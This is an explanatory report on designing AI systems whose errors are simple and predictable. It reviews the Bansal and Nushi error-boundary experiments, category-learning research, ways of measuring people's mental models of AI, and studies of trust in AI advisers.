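# Simple and predictable error boundaries as a design goal for AI systems

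## What is an error boundary, and what makes one simple or predictable?

The error boundary of an AI system separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. The term comes from research on AI-advised decision making, in which a system recommends an action and a person accepts or overrides the recommendation. A person who knows where the system fails can rely on it everywhere else, so it matters where the errors occur as well as how many there are. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) proposes that developers of systems that advise people aim for errors that a short rule describes and that occur whenever, and only when, the rule applies. It also proposes that they choose a system with errors like these over a slightly more accurate one if people make better decisions with it.

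In the running example, a hospital doctor discharging a patient must decide whether to place him in a special outpatient programme, which is costly but makes him less likely to be readmitted. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories, here "will return within 30 days" and "will not") gives her a recommendation, which she can follow or reject. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a shorter workshop paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), the classifier is right for 95% of patients, and after a year of working with it the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients.

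The 95% figure was invented for the example. The study behind the example, *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* (Bayati, Braverman and colleagues, 2014), noted that predictions for individual patients were not widely used, partly because of their limited accuracy. Accuracy in this field is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a patient who returned was given a higher risk score than one who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions* reports published values of 0.60 to 0.63 for general hospital populations, and values as high as 0.88 only in studies of specific high-risk groups with rich data. Real doctors therefore have many more errors to look out for than the doctor in the example.

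### The decision cycle

The doctor and the classifier go through the same four steps with every patient:

1. A case *x* arrives, here the patient's record.
2. The system recommends an action *h(x)*, which may be wrong.
3. The person makes a decision *u*: she accepts the recommendation or overrides it.
4. The environment returns a reward *r*, which depends on her decision, on the best action (which she did not know) and on other costs, such as the time she spent.

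The team's performance is the sum of the rewards over all cases. The rewards include penalties for mistakes and for the effort of doing the work oneself, so few errors alone do not guarantee a high score for a doctor who always ignores the classifier. The scheme covers only doctors who either accept a recommendation or ignore it, and leaves out those who let it shift their opinion a little.

The person learns in the fourth step, and learning is easier in this scheme than in a hospital, where the doctor has to wait thirty days for the outcome. If she enrols a patient and he stays well, she cannot tell whether the programme helped him or the prediction was wrong from the start.

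Bansal and colleagues write the error boundary as a function *f*: (*x*, *h(x)*) → {T, F}, which returns "true" when the system's output is the correct action for that case. The person using the system has a mental model *m*: *x′* → {T, F}, which returns "true" for the cases on which she trusts the system. The prime on *x′* indicates that she judges by the features available to her, which may differ from those the classifier uses. A fuller version of *m* could return a probability, or take account of the recommendation and the system's stated confidence. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the psychological literature, describes mental models as simplified descriptions of systems too complex to understand in full. They contain large gaps and change slowly, so one should not expect *m* to match *f* exactly. Where they differ, she may accept a wrong recommendation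 or override a right one.

Accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a correct one rarely do equal harm. In the experiments that accompanied the proposal, participants earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for overriding the system and doing the task another way. If *p* is the probability that a recommendation is correct, accepting it earns money on average only when 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.8. If a system is right 80% of the time, someone who knows only that figure earns nothing on average, whether they accept every recommendation or override every one. With the same system, someone who knows the error boundary, and so knows exactly which fifth of the cases go wrong, can accept only the correct recommendations and earn an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per case.

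### Error boundary and decision boundary

A classifier also has a decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different answers and is easy to confuse with the error boundary. Suppose that every patient over 65 returns to hospital and no other patient does, but the classifier predicts a return only for patients over 75. Its decision boundary is a single cutoff at 75. Its errors cover patients aged 66 to 75, so its error boundary has two edges, the true cutoff at 65 and the classifier's cutoff at 75.

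In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish the task decision boundary (the true answer for each input), the model decision boundary (the model's answer), and model error (the region where the two disagree). A doctor who could predict every output of the classifier would know the model's boundary at 75 but not the task's boundary at 65. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that explanations of how a model reaches its answers cannot by themselves teach people where it errs, because people also need some intuition about the task.

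The same paper shows that when a question has only two possible answers, a person who sees the system's recommendation and knows whether it is wrong also knows the right answer. Perfect knowledge of the error boundary in a yes-or-no task would therefore let a person solve the task with the system's help. People can realistically learn only a rougher rule, such as "be careful with patients around seventy", and how good that rule can be depends on the system's errors.

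### Parsimony

An error boundary is parsimonious if it is simple to describe. To measure this, Bansal and colleagues write the region of errors as a logical formula in which conditions joined by "and" form a group, and groups joined by "or" form the whole. A classifier that fails on patients who are old *and* have high blood pressure has a boundary of one group with two conditions. Their more complex example fails on patients who are old and have high blood pressure, *or* young and have low blood pressure. This boundary is less parsimonious because it has two groups with two conditions each.

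A system can be more accurate even if its errors take a longer formula to describe, because each added "and" narrows the error region. If each condition holds for half of the patients, independently of the others, one condition covers half of them, two joined by "and" cover a quarter, and three cover an eighth. Each added "or" widens the region, so the number of errors does not depend on the formula's length alone.

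The count also depends on the vocabulary. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a doctor who thinks in terms of "blood pressure typical for the patient's age" could state the two-group rule above as a single condition. Bansal and colleagues concede that a real error boundary may have any mathematical form. They chose formulas of this type because they could control the complexity, and because another choice would have required more assumptions about how people represent a boundary.

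Parsimony is a property of the error boundary, while task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case in the task. With more features, the person has more candidate rules to consider. Three yes-or-no features allow 12 rules made of one group with two conditions, and ten features allow 180. For rules made of two such groups, the maximum rises from 66 with three features to 16,110 with ten. An extra feature may raise the classifier's accuracy but also make its failures harder for the doctor to work out, even if the true rule is as short as before.

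### Stochasticity

A short rule is of little use if it doesn't predict the errors reliably. An error boundary is non-stochastic, or deterministic, when the rule separates all errors from all successes. Two probabilities measure how far a system is from that ideal: P(error | *f*), the chance of an error when a case satisfies the formula, and P(error | not *f*), the chance of an error when it does not. (Here *f* is the formula that describes the failures. The 2019 paper also uses *f* for the function that returns "true" on successes.) For a deterministic boundary, these probabilities are 1 and 0. If the classifier fails on only 90% of the young patients with low blood pressure, the boundary is more stochastic than if it fails on all of them. Errors are one-sided when they occur on some, but not all, of the cases that satisfy the formula and on no other cases. They are two-sided when they also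 occur on cases that don't satisfy it.

A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom satisfy the formula. The doctor knows the formula, overrides the classifier on those 200 and accepts its advice on the other 800. As above, accepting correct advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice loses 16 cents, and overriding earns nothing.

| Errors | P(error \| *f*) | P(error \| not *f*) | Accuracy | Wrong advice accepted | Total payoff |
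|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | 0 | 80% | 0 | $32 |
| One-sided | 0.85 | 0 | 83% | 0 | $32 |
| Two-sided | 0.85 | 0.15 | 71% | 120 | $8 |
| No pattern | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% | 160 | $0 |

The deterministic classifier is worth $32 and the one without a pattern is worth nothing, even though they are equally accurate. The one-sided classifier is three points more accurate than the deterministic one, but the doctor gains nothing from this because its 30 additional correct answers are all for patients on whom she overrides it. She also has more trouble discovering the rule, since some of the cases that should confirm it contradict it; the 2019 experiments found such difficulties in practice. The payoffs of the four classifiers would be closer together if the penalty for accepting wrong advice were milder.

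Determinism is of little use without parsimony. It helps only when the rule describing the errors is short and uses features the person can see. Any classifier that gives one fixed answer to each case has a deterministic error boundary if the rule may be as long as a list of all its failures, but no doctor could remember that list, and it would not help her with the next patient. The two aims can also conflict, because shortening a rule turns the cases it no longer covers into exceptions. Bansal and colleagues mention this conflict and leave developers to decide how to balance them.

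### Where stochastic errors come from

The 2019 paper names three sources, beginning with generalisation. A developer wants the classifier to work on new patients, so she chooses a smoother model, such as a lower-degree polynomial, over one that fits every quirk of the training data. In exchange, she accepts errors on some cases close to the decision boundary. These errors are scattered along the boundary, among very similar patients whom the model classifies correctly.

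Representation mismatch occurs when the person and the system use different features of a case. Patients who differ in the classifier's data may look identical to the doctor, who then cannot understand why the classifier succeeds with one and fails with another. The classifier may have the latest test results and the trends in a patient's physiological state, while the doctor may know that the patient does not take his medicines, a fact missing from the electronic record.

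The third source is what the paper calls inherent stochasticity in the outcome, but its explanation cites missing features and an imperfect understanding of how features interact, which are ignorance rather than chance. The difference matters to a developer because some missing information can be collected. A hospital could record whether a patient has help at home, but nobody can record next week's fall on an icy pavement. For readmission, the evidence points at least partly to ignorance. *Predicting 30-Day Readmission After Stroke*, a meta-analysis of prediction models, found that the models were only modestly good at distinguishing patients who return from those who don't. It attributes this to the incomplete and inconsistent choice of predictors, and concludes that the field has yet to identify a set of causes that holds across hospitals. The models' modest performance doesn't prove ignorance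 by itself, since pure chance would produce the same result.

Adding the missing features also has drawbacks. Features the doctor can see give her more dimensions to keep track of, while features she can't see reduce the classifier's errors but increase the representation mismatch.

### Repeatable output

In computing, "deterministic" usually means that the same input gives the same output on every run. This report calls that property "repeatable output" to distinguish it from a deterministic error boundary.

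Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often give different answers to the same question. They produce text piece by piece, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each piece. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the answers from commercial services vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable piece. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with the load. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and a slight difference is sometimes enough to change the choice of a word. The remedy is to write the calculations so that the batch size doesn't affect them.

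Such a repair makes the output repeatable, but people may still be unable to predict the errors. Imagine a readmission classifier that always returns the same recommendation for the same record, and that fails on exactly those patients whose blood sodium is below a certain value. The doctor's screen does not display sodium. She sees two elderly men with high blood pressure, and the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other, however many times she runs it. The errors look random to her, even though the developer could write the error boundary as a single condition.

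Conversely, a program's error boundary can be easy for a user to learn even if its output is not repeatable. For example, a program might give a different wrong answer every time a user asks it to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but answer everything else correctly.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the "outcome consistency" of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of successful runs, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always solves one half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 1, while an agent that solves every task on half of its attempts scores 0, although both have an accuracy of 50%. But an agent can score 1 even if the tasks it fails have nothing in common that a user could recognise.

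Rabanser and colleagues have a separate dimension for this, predictability, as does *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that draws on their scheme. A system is predictable in this sense if its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. The user can then override the system whenever its confidence is low, without knowing any rule about its failures. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) objects that the 2019 definition leaves out confidence because it marks each output only as right or wrong, and so misses a model that is right but far too unsure, or wrong and far too sure. This is a fair criticism of the function *f*, but the fuller version of the mental model does leave room for confidence, which it takes as an input.

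### When the boundary matters little

Knowing the boundary matters less when the person can easily check each answer. A programmer who asks for a short function can test it and discard it if it fails, whether or not she could have predicted the failure. Rabanser and colleagues describe this kind of human review as a backstop and credit it for the wide use of AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability.

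We can quantify this with the payoffs used earlier. Suppose a check costs *c* cents and reveals for certain whether the recommendation is correct. With a system that is right 80% of the time, somebody who checks every case earns an average of 3.2 − *c* cents per case, regardless of where the errors occur. Somebody who knows a deterministic boundary earns 3.2 cents without checking anything. Knowing the boundary is therefore worth *c*, the cost of the check it saves, up to a maximum of 3.2 cents, above which checking would lose money on average. As *c* approaches zero, so does the value of a predictable boundary. The doctor at discharge is at the opposite extreme, because no test can show her today whether the patient will return within the month. Many tasks fall between the two, and an explanation from the system does not always make checking faster, because, as Bansal and colleagues point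 out, reading one can take as long as solving the problem from scratch.

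## Do people learn simple error boundaries better than complex ones?

A person who works with an AI system has to learn its error boundary from examples, by working out what the system's failures have in common. This is a form of category learning, which psychologists had been studying for decades before the 2019 proposal. Their results are the main reason to expect people to learn short boundaries more easily. Bansal and colleagues then tested the idea with a simulated AI assistant.

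### Learning categories from examples

In their classic 1961 experiment, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins took eight objects that differed in three yes-or-no features, such as colour, size and shape, and divided them into two categories of four. There are 70 ways to do this, but only six differ in structure, as *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains. A rule about colour ("black objects in A, white objects in B"), for example, has the same logic as a rule about size.

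In a Type I problem, one feature decides the category. In Type II, two features decide it together, so white squares and black circles might belong to A, while white circles and black squares belong to B. In Types III, IV and V, one strategy sorts all but one member of each category. Type VI has no useful pattern, so people more or less have to memorise the objects. Participants found Type I easiest, then Type II, then Types III to V (about equally hard), and Type VI hardest. People could memorise the eight objects in any of the six problems, but if they did only that, all six would be equally difficult. According to *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, researchers often take the differences as a sign that people look for rules.

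*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) showed that the length of the shortest rule describing a category predicts how hard the category is to learn. This length, called Boolean complexity, is the number of conditions in the rule. "Black and large, or black and small" contains four conditions, but it means the same as "black", so its complexity is 1. "Black and large, or white and small" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4. Shepard's six types have complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which exactly matches their order of difficulty for people.

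Feldman then tested 41 types of category with three or four features, using drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Participants saw all the amoebas at once for 10 to 20 seconds, with the members of a "species" in the upper half of the screen and the others in the lower half, then sorted them one at a time. They made more mistakes on more complex categories. They also did better when the smaller set was labelled "examples" than when the larger one was. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in the results. Much of the unexplained variation came from categories with four features, so even in this simple setting the length of the rule is only part of what makes a category hard to learn.

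By this measure, an error boundary made up of one group with two conditions has a complexity of 2, and a boundary made up of two such groups usually has a complexity of 4. Labels may affect how easily people learn error boundaries too. A useful system fails less often than it succeeds, so people may learn "it fails on these cases" more easily than "it works on those", even though both describe the same boundary.

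Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's result important within the restricted domain of yes-or-no features and asked how far it would generalise. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, partly answered this when they found that description length also accounted well for how people learned a wide range of two-dimensional categories, including highly irregular ones. There are other explanations for the order of difficulty. *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning* relates the initial difficulty of Shepard's problems to the number of features a person has to consider. According to *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, most contemporary theories assume that people store individual examples and do not summarise them in a rule. The explanation based on the number of features leads to similar advice for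 designing an error boundary, since a short rule usually involves few features.

### The assembly line

In all these experiments, category membership never changed, so an amoeba that belonged to the species once always belonged to it. The participants also only had to learn the category. Someone who uses an AI system makes decisions while learning when the system fails, and each mistake has consequences. Bansal and colleagues built an open-source web game called CAJA to study learning under these conditions.

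The player works on an assembly line and decides whether each passing object is defective. She sees some of its features, such as shape, colour and size, but not its contents. An AI assistant called Marvin has access to all the features and recommends a label. The player can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always produces the right label. Accepting a correct recommendation wins 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16, and computing wins and loses nothing. The game assigns the true labels at random, so the player can learn to predict when Marvin is wrong but not which objects are defective.

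Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 players for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid them an average of $20 an hour. Some features are easier to notice than others, so they gave different players different versions of the same logical rule. For example, Marvin might fail on red squares for one player and on blue circles for another.

To track learning, the researchers compared what workers earned in each round with what someone who knew the error boundary would have earned. The difference shrank as the game went on. It was largest in rounds when Marvin was wrong, because workers who had not yet learned the boundary often accepted Marvin's advice.

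One worker's changing mental model was reconstructed from her clicks. She saw three features, and Marvin failed on every small circle, whatever its colour. After accepting wrong advice about a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. She then accepted wrong advice about small blue circles three times before she learned to override it on those too. Soon afterwards, she again accepted wrong advice about a small red circle. She treated all small circles alike only after that mistake, and from then on she made the best choice every time. Most of her mistakes came before round 45, in the first half of the game.

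Someone who knew that the rule combined exactly two features could have worked it out from only two errors. If Marvin fails on a small red circle, it must fail on all small red objects, all small circles or all red circles. A failure on a small blue circle rules out the two options involving red, which leaves small circles. The worker had seen both failures early on, so her difficulty was drawing the conclusion and keeping it in mind.

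Bansal and colleagues call a mental model like the worker's early one over-fitted, because it misses cases on which the system fails. An over-generalised model includes too many cases, as when the worker distrusts Marvin on all small shapes although it fails only on small circles. The payoffs make the first fault much more noticeable. An over-fitted model costs her 16 cents every time Marvin fails on a case it misses, while an over-generalised one costs her only the 4 cents she could have earned by accepting. Her payoff for computing is zero whether or not Marvin was right, so she cannot tell from the payoff alone that she is being too cautious.

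### More groups, more conditions, more features

Bansal and colleagues tested parsimony by comparing an error boundary defined by one pair of conditions (such as "red and square") with one defined by two pairs (such as "red and square, or small and circle"). Teams earned more with the single pair, as Feldman's results suggested they would.

Earnings also generally fell as the number of visible features rose. With ten visible features, the first error leaves 45 possible two-feature rules, compared with three for the worker above. Each additional error narrows the list, but the worker has to remember which features the errors shared, and most of the features she compares are irrelevant to the rule.

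When the boundary consisted of a single group, teams earned more if the group contained more conditions, although each added condition makes the rule longer. This seems to contradict the first result. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors become more specific and therefore fewer. In their workshop paper, however, they cite the full-length version, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, as showing that workers find it easier to form a mental model of boundaries with fewer conditions. Both results can be true, because teams may earn more with a boundary that is harder to learn if the system makes fewer errors.

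But the same explanation casts doubt on the comparison between one group and two, because an added "or" makes the errors more frequent. If each feature has two equally common values, Marvin fails on a quarter of the objects with the single group above and on half of them with the two groups. Someone who knew the rules perfectly would earn an average of 3 cents per round with one group and 2 cents with two, so the team's earnings would fall by a third even if people learned both rules equally fast.

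Whether this happened depends on how often each kind of object appeared. Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can lead to different team performance, but they do not report Marvin's accuracy in each condition. Their platform let them change the accuracy without changing the boundary, which they did for one group of workers in the study of updates. If they held accuracy constant here, though, it is hard to see why more specific errors would have raised the earnings.

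"Beyond Accuracy" compares the boundaries by workers' total earnings, which mix the effect of learning with the effect of Marvin's accuracy. The paper tracks learning with a different measure, the difference between a worker's earnings and those of somebody who knows the boundary. Using that measure to compare the boundaries would have avoided the problem, because it accounts for the lower maximum when Marvin makes more errors. Feldman's experiments do not have this flaw, since he counted how many objects people sorted correctly and there was no assistant. His results are therefore better evidence than the earnings comparison that short rules are easier to learn.

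### Errors that do not follow the rule exactly

In the earlier experiments, Marvin failed if and only if the object satisfied the rule. Bansal and colleagues then made the errors less regular, using the four settings below. They recorded the percentage of workers who made the best choice in each round.

| Errors | P(error \| rule applies) | P(error \| rule does not apply) | Workers making the best choice |
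|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | 0 | rose to 100% |
| One-sided | 0.85 | 0 | rose to 100% |
| One-sided, less reliable | 0.7 | 0 | rose to 100% |
| Two-sided | 0.85 | 0.15 | stayed near 50% |

The contrast between one-sided and two-sided errors makes sense given what a worker can conclude from a single failure. If she is unsure whether the rule for Marvin's errors covers all small circles or only small red ones, and Marvin fails on a small blue circle, then with one-sided errors she knows the rule covers all small circles, because Marvin never fails where the rule does not apply. A success on a small blue circle might mislead her for a while, but she will eventually see Marvin fail on one and correct her mistake.

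With two-sided errors, no single observation can prove a rule or rule it out. If Marvin fails on a small blue circle, "small circles" becomes about 5.7 times more likely relative to "small red circles" than before (0.85 divided by 0.15), but 15% of observations of small blue circles will favour the wrong rule. A perfect statistician would still need only about four small blue circles, on average, to favour the right rule by 100 to 1, which would take about 32 rounds if there were eight equally common kinds of object. The workers therefore had enough information to choose between two such rules, but with many rules to consider and no way of knowing which failures were exceptions, they barely improved.

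The workers also had less reason to look for the rule. In the earlier example of the clinic with 1,000 patients, a doctor who knew the rule earned $8 with errors at these rates, down from $32. Some workers who seemed unable to learn the rule may have decided it was not worth the effort.

Bansal and colleagues describe their results both as the percentage of workers who made the correct decision and as the percentage who chose the optimal action. If they scored each choice by whether Marvin turned out to be right in that round, even someone who knew the rule would have scored only 85% in the two-sided setting. The observed 50% is far below that, so scoring alone cannot explain the result.

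The scoring matters more for another observation by Bansal and colleagues. When Marvin failed on 70% of the objects that satisfied the rule, there were more rounds in which it was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. They see this as evidence that even one-sided noise makes it harder to trust Marvin and learn the boundary. But if the rule applied in those rounds, the distrust was sensible, because Marvin was right about only 30% of such objects.

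### The excluded workers

Before analysing the results, Bansal and colleagues removed the worst-performing quarter of workers to exclude people who clicked through the game without trying. But an honest worker who never finds the rule also earns little, so the filter probably removed some of the people whose difficulties the experiments were meant to reveal.

Removing the lowest quarter of each group could either shrink or widen the difference between simple and complex boundaries. Suppose 10% of workers never learn a simple boundary, 40% never learn a complex one, and they all end up at the bottom of their groups. After the removal, the shares fall to 0% and 20%, and the difference shrinks from 30 points to 20. If the shares start at 30% and 60%, they fall to about 7% and 47%, and the difference grows from 30 points to 40. In both examples the remaining workers learn better than the original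 group did, so the figure of 100% in the one-sided settings does not mean that everybody can learn such boundaries.

The groups were also small, with 18 or 19 workers left per condition if Bansal and colleagues removed a quarter of each group. They report no significance tests for the differences.

There is another reason to be cautious about learning experiments on Mechanical Turk. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk* mostly reproduced laboratory results in its earlier experiments on reaction times, but some of its learning experiments at first did not match the laboratory results. In February 2012, it repeated Shepard's six problems with 234 participants, and another 56 people started but did not finish. The study excluded seven participants who admitted to using pen and paper. Notes would also affect results in CAJA, since Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could cope with a slightly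 more complex boundary if they had a scratchpad that recorded the errors they had seen.

The game also leaves out most of what an expert knows. A doctor may reject a recommendation because it makes no medical sense, even if she doesn't know when the system usually fails. CAJA rules this out by design. This makes it easier to study how people learn an error boundary, but the results cannot show how much the boundary matters to people who can spot errors in other ways. The workers also received feedback after every decision, while the doctor in the readmission example has to wait a month. Her system's error boundary might have to be simpler than Marvin's for her to learn it.

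### Measuring what people believe

An override shows that a person distrusted one recommendation, but not why. A worker who overrides Marvin on a small red circle may believe that it fails on small circles or on red objects, or she may have just lost 16 cents and become cautious. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that the 2019 experiments measured how well people performed the task and did not capture their mental models directly.

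Researchers can also ask people whether they understand the system's errors, but people who say yes may be mistaken. Predictions are easier to check. The participant guesses whether the system will succeed on the next case, perhaps for a small reward, and the researcher compares the guess with the outcome. The researcher could also vary one feature at a time to work out which rule the participant is using. Predictions can also reveal an over-generalised mental model that barely reduces the participant's earnings in the game.

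Kelly and colleagues had 203 Mechanical Turk workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own total score and that of either another person or an AI system. The AI answers came from language models chosen to match the human scores on each topic. Two thirds of the workers learned the true scores after making their estimates, and the rest did not.

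To analyse the estimates, Kelly and colleagues adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer depends on the difference between a test-taker's ability *a* and the difficulty *d* of the question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

If ability (*a*) and difficulty (*d*) are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%, and it rises as ability exceeds difficulty. Examiners normally estimate *a* and *d* from people's answers. Kelly and colleagues estimated them from what the workers believed about somebody else's score, so *a* became perceived ability and *d* perceived difficulty. The model can include a separate ability for each topic, so researchers can test whether people think an AI system has strengths and weaknesses or just one general level of skill.

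Without feedback, the workers expected the AI system to answer 3 more questions out of 12 than they did themselves, but expected another person to answer only 0.8 more. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a person's, and somebody who expects a system to be about equally good at everything has little reason to look for a pattern in its failures.

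Kelly and colleagues' method measures people's beliefs about how often a system succeeds on a type of question, not whether they know when it fails. If a system answered every question about European cities correctly and every question about Asian cities incorrectly, a person might estimate its score on "cities" perfectly without noticing the boundary. Testing whether people had learned the boundary would require dividing the questions into those about European cities and those about Asian cities.

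*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez et al., 2026) reviewed 88 studies that tried to establish people's mental models of AI systems, and found that researchers' methods depended more on the type of system and the habits of their field than on any theory of what a mental model is. Researchers asked about a particular system in some studies and about AI in general in others. Depending on the study, they looked for beliefs about how a system behaves, beliefs about how it works inside, or comparisons with people or familiar things. Only beliefs about how a particular system behaves can show whether someone knows its error boundary, and a person may have these beliefs without understanding how the system works.

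### Later tests

Direct tests of the 2019 findings are still rare. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI errors. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a related study using a strategy game, reports that players who better understood the failures researchers planted in an AI also worked better with it.

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports a more realistic test, in which people watched videos of blood vessels and decided, with advice from an AI assistant, whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. One version of the assistant rarely missed a stalled vessel but made more errors on flowing ones, another had the opposite tendency, and a third was balanced. By the end, 72% of the users said they did not know or were unsure what types of errors the assistant made. Of the 33 users of the two unbalanced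 versions who gave an answer about where the assistant erred more, 9 named the right kind of vessel and 21 thought it made equally many errors on both.

These results may not count against the claim that people learn simple boundaries easily, even though "it makes more errors on flowing vessels" is a very short rule. The assistant also failed on some stalled vessels, and Marvin's workers had barely learned either when errors were two-sided. Users also could not apply the rule directly, because whether the vessel was flowing was the very question they were trying to answer. They would have had to restate it in terms of the assistant's advice, for example as "be careful when it says that a vessel has stalled".

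Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. The tasks came roughly in order of difficulty to make the pattern easy to notice. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that they would receive 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Their average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw errors on hard ones (25 cents), although Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more.

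They suggest that a pattern can be clear to people even if it is not what they expected. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's, since it is excellent at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people can easily predict what it can do. If this is right, developers who want people to learn a system's errors do not have to make it fail on the same tasks as people. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because a bid also reflects how well somebody expects to describe the diagram to the tool. The experiment also had no group for whom the errors followed no pattern, so the results cannot show how much the participants gained from being able to see one. Anthis and colleagues recommend that future experiments vary both how easily people can learn the pattern and how difficult the tasks with errors are.

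## Do people prefer and trust an AI more when its errors are predictable?

A person may do better work with a predictable AI system but not trust it more, or trust it but still choose another system. Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line experiments measured how well workers did with Marvin, but not whether they liked it or would have picked it over another assistant. This matters to developers because if doctors make better decisions with a predictable classifier but prefer a more accurate one with scattered errors, hospitals may never buy the predictable one.

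### Predictability as a part of trust

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), argue that trust guides how much people rely on a machine that is too complex for them to understand completely. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in an uncertain situation where she is vulnerable. By this account, a doctor who knew the exact error boundary of her classifier would need little trust in it, because she would know when to follow its advice.

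In Muir's 1994 model, predictability is one of three components of trust. According to Lee's 2020 doctoral thesis, trust in this model starts as faith, is then based on the machine's dependability, and is finally based on its predictability. This order fits what we know about learning error boundaries, because a new user has not yet seen the system fail and has to take it on faith. But predictability alone is not enough for trust, because a machine that always fails is also perfectly predictable.

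More trust is not always better. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) distinguishes the calibration of trust from its resolution. Trust is well calibrated if its level matches the system's abilities, and it has good resolution if people trust the system in the situations it can handle and not in others. If a classifier classifies 80% of patients correctly, a doctor who follows its advice for a random 80% of them has well-calibrated trust but no resolution. Knowing the error boundary would improve the resolution of her trust, and she might then trust the classifier less on some patients. A single question about how much she trusts it would not measure this improvement.

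### Steady and erratic aim

Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) directly varied the predictability of errors in *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*. Thirty people, mostly postgraduate students, played a video game in which they protected cities by shooting down missiles. An AI agent aimed the crosshair, but players could take over at any time, and only they could fire. A new missile appeared every four seconds in the easiest round and every second in the hardest, so players had to correct the agent while the game went on.

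Two of the agents had a steady bias, so their aim was always off in the same direction for a given player, such as too high and too far to the right. Two others had no such bias, and their aim varied at random. In simulations without a player, one agent of each type hit about 70% of the missiles and the other about 30%. Everyone also played once without help and once with a flawless agent.

Each session had three 90-second rounds. After every round with an agent, players rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11, and after every session they completed a standard workload questionnaire. The table gives the averages.

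| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Seconds of manual aiming per round | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 | – | – |
| 70% accurate, steady bias | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 70% accurate, random errors | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| 30% accurate, steady bias | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| 30% accurate, random errors | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Flawless | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.6 |

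With the more accurate agents, a steady bias helped on every measure. Players destroyed more missiles, spent half as much time aiming, reported a lower workload and trusted the agents 1.5 points more. All of these differences were statistically significant.

With the less accurate agents, a steady bias slightly lowered players' workload but made no difference to their trust. Players also did no better with the steadily biased agent than alone. Daronnat and colleagues concede that they made these agents too inaccurate for players to notice how the errors differed. Players may instead have noticed the pattern but seen no reason to trust an agent that missed 70% of the time.

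Even with the more accurate agents, players may have trusted the steadily biased one more because they did better with it, not because they valued predictability for its own sake. The two agents performed equally well on their own, but players destroyed more missiles with the steadily biased one, and they rated their trust after seeing how each round had gone. To rule out this explanation, an experiment would have to compare agents that people perform equally well with.

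The agents' errors were also predictable in a different sense from the errors in Marvin's case. Players who know an agent's steady bias can predict how it will miss, whereas users need to know a system's error boundary to predict when it will be wrong. If the agent always aims too high, the player can lower every shot without knowing which ones would have missed. A doctor whose classifier fails on certain patients has to recognise those patients first. A developer who found a constant bias could also remove it with a line of code, so users would rarely encounter one. Errors that come from missing information are much harder to remove.

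### Partners in a card game

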